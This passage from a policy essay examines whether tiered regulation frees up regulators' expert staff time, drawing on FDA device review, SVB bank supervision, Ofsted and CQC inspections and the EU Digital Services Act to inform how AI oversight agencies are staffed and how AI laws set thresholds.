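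In 1987 an FDA official testified that staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full review and 20 hours on each clearance. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated both figures in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), and lower courts have repeated the 20-hour figure ever since. *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours* (Shapiro, 2015) counted at least 52 federal opinions that used the 20-hour figure and called it "hopelessly outdated". Shapiro's law firm had recently helped prepare a clearance submission of about 8,000 pages.

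The gap between the routes was still large in 2005, when the FDA spent about $18,200 to review a clearance and about $870,000 to review a full application, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009). But Shapiro points out that the FDA had exempted many low-risk devices from review, so the remaining submissions were more complex on average. An agency that exempts its simplest filings therefore saves less time per filing than the average review takes.

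The 1987 figures partly support the case for tiers, because they suggest that small filings can take up staff time an agency could spend on large ones. Manufacturers sent in about 55 clearance submissions for every full application. At 20 hours each, those 55 took 1,100 hours to review, nearly as long as one full application.

However, most high-risk devices weren't getting full reviews. The 1976 law let class III devices take the lighter route if they were equivalent to devices sold before that year, until the FDA called for full applications. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that the FDA could not keep up with full reviews, so the lighter route became the usual one. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 class III devices introduced since 1976 had taken it. Reviewing 1,000 devices in full would have taken 1.2 million hours, about a year's work for 750 people.

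One of the devices that took the lighter route was a Medtronic pacemaker lead. It belonged to the top tier, but the FDA gave it the review of a much less dangerous product and cleared it in under two months in 1982. Lora Lohr, the patient in the Supreme Court case, needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, and her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

In 1990 Congress told the FDA to move each of these older device types into a lower class or set a schedule for requiring full approval. The FDA had still not finished almost two decades later. GAO found that from 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions, covering 24 device types, by the lighter route and approved 170 original applications in full. Twenty of the 24 types could still take the lighter route in October 2008, and FDA officials gave no date for changing this. GAO's *Medical Devices*,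 a 2011 follow-up, described progress as "limited".

Cost helps explain the delay. The FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions by the lighter route in those five years. At 2005 prices, those reviews cost about $6 million, and full reviews would have cost nearly $300 million. The FDA could have avoided part of the cost of full reviews by moving safer device types to a lower class, as it proposed for 38 types in March 1999. But each move required a new regulation, which also took staff time.

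### The exemptions of 1997

Congress also tried to free staff from work on the lowest-risk devices. A 1997 law directed the FDA to concentrate on the devices with the greatest risks and benefits. It exempted class I devices from clearance unless they were important for preventing harm to health or might pose an unreasonable risk. According to *Device Industry Wins Big in FDA Reform*, in the trade publication MD+DI, legislators also told the agency not to move low-risk devices into a higher class just to avoid exempting them.

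The FDA's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1999* (1999) states that its device centre had exempted more than 230 types of device since the start of 1998, which cut clearance submissions by several hundred a year. Total submissions fell to 4,458, the fewest since 1982. The centre said that this let it "focus more on high-impact devices", but it did not report how many staff hours moved to those devices.

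The exemptions probably saved little staff time. If they removed 500 submissions a year and each would have taken 20 hours, they saved 10,000 hours a year. That is about six people's work in an office of more than 300, or enough time for eight full reviews at the 1987 rate.

Full approvals did get faster in the 1990s, but most of the improvement came before the exemptions:

| Fiscal year | Full applications received | Average time to approval |
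|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Not given | 27.1 months |
| 1997 | 70 | 16.6 months |
| 1998 | 55 | 12.4 months |
| 1999 | 72 | 12.5 months |

The exemptions began partway through fiscal 1998, when the office also received fewer full applications, so even that year's improvement may have had another cause. In 1999, the first full year with the exemptions, the average time barely changed. The office approved 45 applications, one fewer than the year before, and the number waiting rose from 70 to 87.

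The office was also losing staff. The FDA's *Office of Device Evaluation Annual Report Fiscal Year 1998* describes a planned staff reduction of about 2.5% through attrition. Fourteen scientific reviewers left that year and only five joined. The office had 340 employees at the end of fiscal 1998 and 330 a year later, according to the FDA's *Office of Device Evaluation Annual Report Fiscal Year 1999*. Nothing suggests that the exemptions caused these losses, but the losses could easily have offset a saving of six people.

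The centre had other work to do too. In 1999 its director wrote that no special issue had mattered more that year than making sure medical devices would keep working through the Y2K bug. This was sensible, since a failed dialysis machine could kill someone. It also shows how quickly an urgent new task can take up time an agency meant to spend on something else.

From 2003 to 2007, manufacturers listed more than 50,000 devices with the FDA, and about 67% of them needed no review before sale. The agency had exempted most low-risk devices but still hadn't given every type of high-risk device a full review. The exemptions may well have been worthwhile, because they spared manufacturers a lot of paperwork for products such as reading glasses, but there is little sign that they solved the shortage of staff for reviewing high-risk devices.

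### Workplace inspections in Britain

In Britain, lighter workplace safety inspection coincided with spending cuts. In 2005 the Hampton Review recommended fewer visits to low-risk businesses. In March 2011 the government went much further and told the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to cut its planned inspections by about a third, or 11,000 a year. The HSE was also losing about 35% of its government funding over four years.

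Ministers had set the funding cut the previous autumn, so legislators weren't reacting to a lighter workload. The cut took the savings from fewer inspections before inspectors could spend the time at more dangerous sites. An agency in this position can still protect its high-risk work by dropping the rest, which is better than cutting everything equally, but it shouldn't expect to have more time for that high-risk work than before.

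The government also cut most planned inspections of farms, quarries, and health and social care, although it considered them comparatively high-risk. It argued that inspections there were unlikely to do much good. This may have been right for some of them, but an agency under financial pressure has an obvious reason to reach that conclusion.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids having to move staff between tiers by giving the top tier its own supervisor. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have the heaviest duties. The European Commission supervises those duties, and national authorities handle most smaller services. A small web forum in Portugal therefore can't take up the Commission's time, and exempting it would free no Commission staff.

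The Commission charges the largest services a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, which makes supervision less vulnerable to a general budget cut. A platform's fee depends partly on its number of users and cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a huge platform that makes no profit pays nothing.

Meta and TikTok challenged their supervisory fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for them because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. A dedicated fee can therefore protect a supervisor's budget but also create more work for its lawyers.

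Even with its own money and staff, the Commission has taken a long time over contested cases. It opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later, in a decision that covered only part of the case. By contrast, in 2024 it took 105 days to close a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, after TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

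### Shortages of AI experts

AI agencies have trouble hiring and keeping the staff they would need for frontier work. Low pay is one obstacle at the EU AI Office. Transformer reported in 2025 that all of the office's staff must also be EU citizens, and that hiring takes months, during which candidates sometimes take other jobs. At least two people left the office that year for the UK's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

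Despite the shortage, the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring. But someone who has spent three years checking copyright policies can't just take over one of the unfilled safety jobs. Even at the British institute, which has no filings to process, only about 90 of roughly 250 staff (36%) were technical in August 2025. That is a somewhat larger share than the imaginary agency's 10 in 40, but not all of the 90 could lead a test for biological risks.

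In the United States, the main trouble has been turnover. The federal testing centre CAISSI hired a director in April 2026 and lost that director within days, according to ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director.

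The centre may also lose some of its most experienced people to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Supporters of closer ties to the White House hope those ties will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that politics will affect its findings. A lighter rule for small developers would not have kept those three officials at the centre.

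The US Defense Department has a similar problem with its own AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to keep military AI safe and lawful. By February 2026, the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department had 378 uses of AI at the time, or 126 per filled position.

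The office's other work also interfered with coordination. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of generative AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO findings. Four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during those months.

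The Pentagon office oversees its own department, not private developers, so its experience is only a loose guide to what a regulator would face. But it shows that authorized jobs can go unfilled. If the hypothetical agency could fill only three of its 10 expert jobs, each frontier developer would get 480 hours of expert time a year, however few forms the general staff had to read.

### Charging the top tier

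Legislators could make the firms in the top tier pay for their own supervision, as New York plans to do. If an expert costs $400,000 a year including overheads, ten more would cost $4 million, or $400,000 for each of the 10 frontier developers. That is only 0.04% of the research budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research. The extra experts would double the staff time available for each developer from 1,600 hours to 3,200, without changing the duties of smaller firms.

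Many AI laboratories spend far more than they earn, so they would pay nothing under a fee cap copied from the Digital Services Act. A fee based on research spending or training compute would avoid this problem. The money would also have to go directly to the agency, because legislators could spend a payment into general funds on anything.

The main objection is that the agency would depend financially on the firms it supervises. With only 10 firms paying equal shares, losing one would cut fee income by a tenth, so officials might hesitate to move a harmless developer out of the tier. A large firm might also threaten to stop a risky project or move it abroad if the agency examined it too closely. Setting the total budget in advance and dividing it among the remaining firms would reduce this problem, but the last few firms could then face a large bill.

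Fees don't guarantee faster work either. The FDA's device centre had no overdue applications in fiscal 1998, when it received no user fees. GAO found that after Congress introduced fees in 2002, the average time to a final decision on a full application rose from 462 days for fiscal 2003 to 627 days for fiscal 2008. The fees probably didn't cause the delay, since applications may have become harder.

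In 2009 the standard fee for a full application was $200,725, less than a quarter of what a review had cost the FDA four years earlier. An AI agency whose fees covered a similar share of the cost of its reviews would need public money for most of its work, and the legislature could cut that money.

### Paying experts more

Extra money helps an agency hire experts only if the law lets it pay them enough. Britain exempted its AI institute from some civil service limits, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, has compared it to a start-up within government. Such an exemption addresses the shortage of experts more directly than tiered regulation does.

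It would not let a government match pay at the leading laboratories, where Transformer reports that technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. But an agency doesn't need to attract everyone. Some people will accept much less money to work on public safety, though fewer will do so if they also face a six-month wait and a weak computer.

The usual objection is that special pay is unfair to other officials. A lawyer who handles a billion-dollar case might reasonably resent a new colleague who earns twice as much for testing chatbots. Public bodies can also compete for the same few people, as the moves from Brussels to London suggest, and a raise at one may only draw staff from another. Higher pay increases the total number of experts working for public bodies only if it draws people out of the laboratories or persuades more people to train.

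Training might be the best use for the hours that tiers save. Suppose the imaginary agency gives five of its general staff a year, or 8,000 hours in total, to learn how to evaluate models. If all five succeed, they add 8,000 expert hours every year afterwards, or 800 for each frontier developer. Tiers would make it much easier to spare those five people. The agency would then have to keep the laboratories from hiring them as soon as they finished training.

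### Accredited outside auditors

An agency could also approve private organizations to do some of its reviews. The FDA tried this for moderate-risk medical devices. In fiscal 1999, manufacturers could have sent about 1,200 submissions to outside reviewers, but they sent only 32. If each outside review saved the agency at most 20 hours, the 32 together saved at most 640 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

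Submissions sent to an outside reviewer took an average of 57 days from the reviewer's receipt to the FDA's final decision, compared with 105 days for similar ones that went straight to the agency. Manufacturers may have avoided outside review because they had to pay for it, while the FDA's own review was free. An AI law could avoid that problem by requiring outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers.

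Compulsory audits could add far more expert time than the agency has. If auditors spent 3,000 hours a year at each of 10 frontier developers, total expert time would nearly triple, though the agency's experts would have to spend some of their time checking the results. But 30,000 hours is the work of about 19 experts, and auditors would recruit them from the same places as the agency. If they hired three of the agency's ten experts, the remaining seven would have only 1,120 hours a year for each developer, including time spent checking the audits.

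Auditors also have an incentive to please whoever chooses and pays them. A laboratory that can pick its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions, and an auditor with only 10 possible clients needs to keep most of them. The agency could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

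## What happens below the threshold

Outside auditors, better pay and fees from large developers would all add expert time for the top tier, but none for developers below the threshold. An agency that ignores those developers takes a risk. Officials in banking, education and healthcare have taken the same risk and later examined organizations they had treated as safe.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. It put much of their money into bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

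After the 2008 financial crisis, American law placed extra duties on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, apply extra duties to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed's 2019 "tailoring" rules then sorted large banks into four categories, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) later entered the one with the lightest requirements. In July 2018 the Fed had also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the Fed's April 2023 review of SVB's failure, the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

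SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to *SVB failure signals Fed's need for a speed rethink*. For much of that time it was in the Fed's programme for regional banks, which used a scoring model to limit examiners' time at banks that seemed low-risk. Examiners spent fewer hours on SVB each year from 2017 to 2019, even as it grew, and the pandemic cut their hours again in 2020. They rated the bank "Satisfactory" every year and rated its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) "Strong".

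SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold in February 2021, but the Fed had no plan for moving it from the regional-bank team to the large-bank team. Staff told reviewers that they had not stepped up supervision earlier partly because senior officials worried about applying the tougher rules too soon. The regional team kept the bank until July to finish its yearly ratings, while the large-bank team was still forming. In March, the Fed's San Francisco office asked for 12 more people, which would bring the large-bank team to 20, and it got approval in June. At the end of 2022, the team had 15 people.

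The new team quickly found problems, and in November 2021 it told SVB that the bank's liquidity management was below the expected standard. The team also considered rating the bank's governance "deficient" that autumn. But officials decided they didn't yet have enough evidence, since the regional team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The lower rating came in August 2022. An informal enforcement agreement was still a draft when the bank failed, 16 months after the liquidity warning.

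### Whether the tiers were to blame

The Federal Reserve's review also worked out what SVB would have owed if Congress and the Fed had left the earlier rules alone:

| Requirement | Rules SVB was under | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| The bank's own liquidity stress tests | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | None yet | Full |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to count them |

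The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank can easily sell with the money it might have to pay out in a bad month. On the full version, SVB would have scored about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, below the 100% minimum. To meet the minimum, it would have needed another $8 billion in such assets in December and $14 billion in February. A reduced version would have applied to SVB from late 2023, and the bank would have passed that version in both December 2022 and February 2023.

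This is good evidence that the lighter tier hid a weakness, but weaker evidence that the old rules would have saved the bank. The review says SVB might have kept its assets and foreign business small enough to avoid the old requirements. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

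Some people blame supervisors instead. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes the argument that SVB had basic problems, such as exposure to interest rates, which the standards for all banks should have caught. The Fed's inspector general found that supervisors had failed to adapt as SVB grew and had not scrutinized its interest rate risk (ABA Banking Journal, 2023, *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (quoted in Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* also disputes the Fed's claim that the 2018 law was to blame, and points to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises.

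The effects of SVB's tier and of poor supervision are hard to separate before 2021, because the tier helped determine how many hours examiners spent at the bank and how experienced they were. The review notes that examiners from the regional pool may have known little about managing risk at a bank of SVB's size. The tier explains much less after July 2021, because SVB then had a dedicated team that knew about its weaknesses, and the Fed still acted slowly.

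At first, the Fed responded with more supervision. In February 2024 Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was assessing large or fast-growing regional banks more often, while smaller and simpler banks would notice little difference (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

More recently, the Fed has moved towards lighter rules. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, reported in June that a proposed update to the thresholds could benefit Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express, among others. In October the Fed was planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

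Bowman has also commissioned a new review of the failure from an outside firm, Starling. In a June letter, senators objected that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bowman said the early results supported new reporting practices for supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). But Appel concludes from the new report that decisions by the Fed's board made the collapse possible (Appel, 2026, *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*).

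### Outstanding schools in England

In 2012 the British government exempted primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if Ofsted, the school inspectorate, had graded them "outstanding", the highest of four grades. Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if it changed significantly or if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns. In 2018/19 it inspected 11% of the exempt schools.

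The exemption ended in 2020. By then 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a full, graded inspection, according to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022). Ofsted gave 371 of them a graded inspection in 2021/22. Only 17% kept the top grade, while 62% dropped to "good" and 21% received one of the two lowest grades.

These schools were probably worse than the average exempt school, because Ofsted began with those that had gone longest without inspection, more than 13 years on average. Many had changed head teachers in that time. Ofsted had also made "outstanding" harder to earn in 2019, so a school could lose the grade without getting worse.

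Later results were better. Over the three school years from 2021 to 2024, 30% of previously exempt schools kept their outstanding grade at a graded inspection, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024). Among all outstanding schools, including some that had never been exempt, the share rose from 16% in the first year to 39% in the third. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* lists several possible reasons. Schools inspected later had gone less time since their previous inspection, and some had learned what the new standard required. Inspectors may also have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death.

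A fairer comparison uses schools that Ofsted visited in the same year. In shorter inspections in 2023/24, inspectors at 38% of previously exempt schools doubted that the school still deserved its top grade, compared with 26% at other outstanding schools. The gap suggests the exemption did some harm, but far less than the 17% figure implies. This comparison is still rough, because the exemption never covered nursery or special schools.

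Ofsted's figures also suggest that its risk assessments were poor at finding schools in decline. During the exemption, it mostly visited schools that had prompted concerns or changed significantly. In about 71% of those visits, the school lost its top grade, and in 20% it received one of the two lowest. The schools in the 2021/22 group had been through many risk assessments without triggering an inspection, yet 83% lost the top grade and 21% received one of the two lowest. The tougher standard probably explains part of this, but if the assessments had worked well, these schools should have done much better than those that had prompted concerns.

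Most of the downgraded schools were still good, and only 3% of the 371 failed to keep pupils safe. But skipping inspections created work for Ofsted later. The government gave Ofsted extra money to catch up after the pandemic and inspect every school by August 2025.

### Risk scores for English hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers. In 2013 it introduced a tool to score the risk at each hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals. The tool used about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator added zero, one or two points, and the CQC placed the trust in one of six risk bands based on its total as a percentage of the maximum.

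In *Intelligent Monitoring*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large specialist teams. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors gave it one of the two lowest of the four ratings.

| Risk before the inspection | Inspections | Trust performing poorly |
|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1 to 3) | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Low (bands 4 to 6) | 53 | 43 (81%) |

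The tool was right in 49 of the 103 cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. It was somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 22% of trusts in the riskiest band "inadequate", compared with 9% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An agency that had visited only the riskiest band would have missed seven of the 13 inadequate trusts.

A different tool might have done better, because this one gave every indicator the same weight and used figures for whole trusts, which can hide one bad department. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable. About 80% of the trusts were performing poorly, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

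The American workplace study found that past injuries predicted future ones fairly well, but injuries are easy to count. Assessing how well an AI developer manages its risks is probably closer to assessing a hospital's quality of care, which is a matter of judgement. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that without a reliable predictive tool, the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose at random, even if each trust then waits longer for an inspection.

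The idea of automatic warnings persists in a government health plan, which calls for an AI system that would monitor health data and prompt rapid CQC inspections, according to Pulse's *CQC will use AI to prompt inspection*.

### How problems grow in a lower tier

**Risk changes after classification.** SVB almost tripled in size in two years, and some schools kept their outstanding grade while nearly everything else about them changed. An AI developer could grow even faster. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue rises from $400 million one year to $3 billion the next keeps its lighter duties until the second year ends. A model can also become more dangerous while its developer stays small, for example if users find a better way to fine-tune it.

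**Small harms add up.** Suppose that each of the imaginary agency's 5,000 low-risk developers does $250,000 of harm a year, perhaps through wrongful job rejections or bad financial advice. The total is $1.25 billion, which is more than the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, though the law counts only damage from a single incident. No one developer would seem worth a visit, which is one reason people dispute the label "low-risk". If many of these developers build on the same model, one defect could cause much of the harm, and fixing it might be cheap once somebody noticed the pattern.

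**An agency that doesn't inspect organisations below the threshold loses the data it needs to reclassify them.** Griffiths and colleagues could test the CQC's tool only because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust, whatever its score. If it had inspected only the riskiest band, it would have found six inadequate trusts and might have concluded that the tool worked. Old data can also mislead. SVB's "Satisfactory" rating from the lighter programme later made the new team hesitate to downgrade the bank.

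### Safeguards and their cost in staff time

An agency can limit these problems without fully supervising the lower tier. The table shows estimates of how many of the imaginary agency's 64,000 yearly staff hours four safeguards would take.

| Safeguard | Assumed work each year | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks in the lower tier | 100 visits of 40 hours | 4,000 |
| Incident reports from every developer | 500 reports, 4 hours each | 2,000 |
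| Power to move a system into the top tier | 10 cases of 200 hours | 2,000 |
| Scheduled review of the threshold | Two people for three months | 800 |

The four safeguards together take 8,800 hours, about 14% of the agency's time. Under tiered regulation, they reduce the time spent on each of the 10 frontier developers from 6,000 hours to 5,120. By the formula used earlier, this raises the remaining harm at the frontier from about 14% to 16% of its potential.

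The burden is greater if experts have to do the work. General staff could make many of the random visits, but deciding whether a small model belongs in the top tier takes technical skill. If only 10 of the 40 staff have that skill, the 2,000 hours for these cases would take an eighth of their time.

Random checks are much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. If 20% of low-risk developers ignore their duties, 100 visits will find about 20 of them. If those visits find nothing dangerous, the agency can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of developers are dangerous, which could still be almost 150 of the 5,000. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 visits, or 12,000 hours.

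Incident reports take up the agency's time only when something goes wrong, but the estimate of that time depends heavily on the definition of an incident. The table assumes that each developer has one reportable incident every ten years. If a vague definition led each developer to file two reports a year, reading them would take 40,000 hours. Reports also arrive after the incident, so they are more useful for harms that recur than for a catastrophe that happens once.

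An agency with the power to move a system into the top tier may still be reluctant to use that power. Congress let the Fed apply extra requirements to banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, but the Fed chose lighter requirements with long transition periods. Random checks and incident reports would make this power more useful by showing staff where to look.

A scheduled review takes few resources, but it may not make the rules stricter. Banks pressed for higher thresholds before 2018, and the Fed's present review could raise them again. An AI agency would also need information about firms below the threshold to judge whether the threshold was in the right place. Without it, the review would rely mostly on public benchmarks and complaints from firms already in the top tier.

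### Which safeguards the AI laws contain

The EU AI Act gives the most scope for random checks, because the AI Office could request technical documentation from a random sample of the providers that must keep it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put no comparable duties on developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so officials have little to check below that threshold.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident reports only from frontier developers, and the EU requires them for general-purpose models only at the higher tier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed some of SB 53's categories to incidents that cause harm. California may therefore receive few reports of near misses.

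Only the EU has a clear power to move an individual model into the top tier. Article 52 of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models in that tier, so outsiders can point out any that are missing.

California's yearly review of its definitions can produce only recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, so moving the threshold now requires a new law. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without one. New York's new office could study whether to move the threshold as part of its rule-making, though it probably couldn't extend the law to developers outside the statute's definitions.

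The EU also does the most to prevent a late handover like SVB's. Providers must give notice once they know a model will cross the compute threshold, so the AI Office may have months to assign staff before training ends. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases a model.
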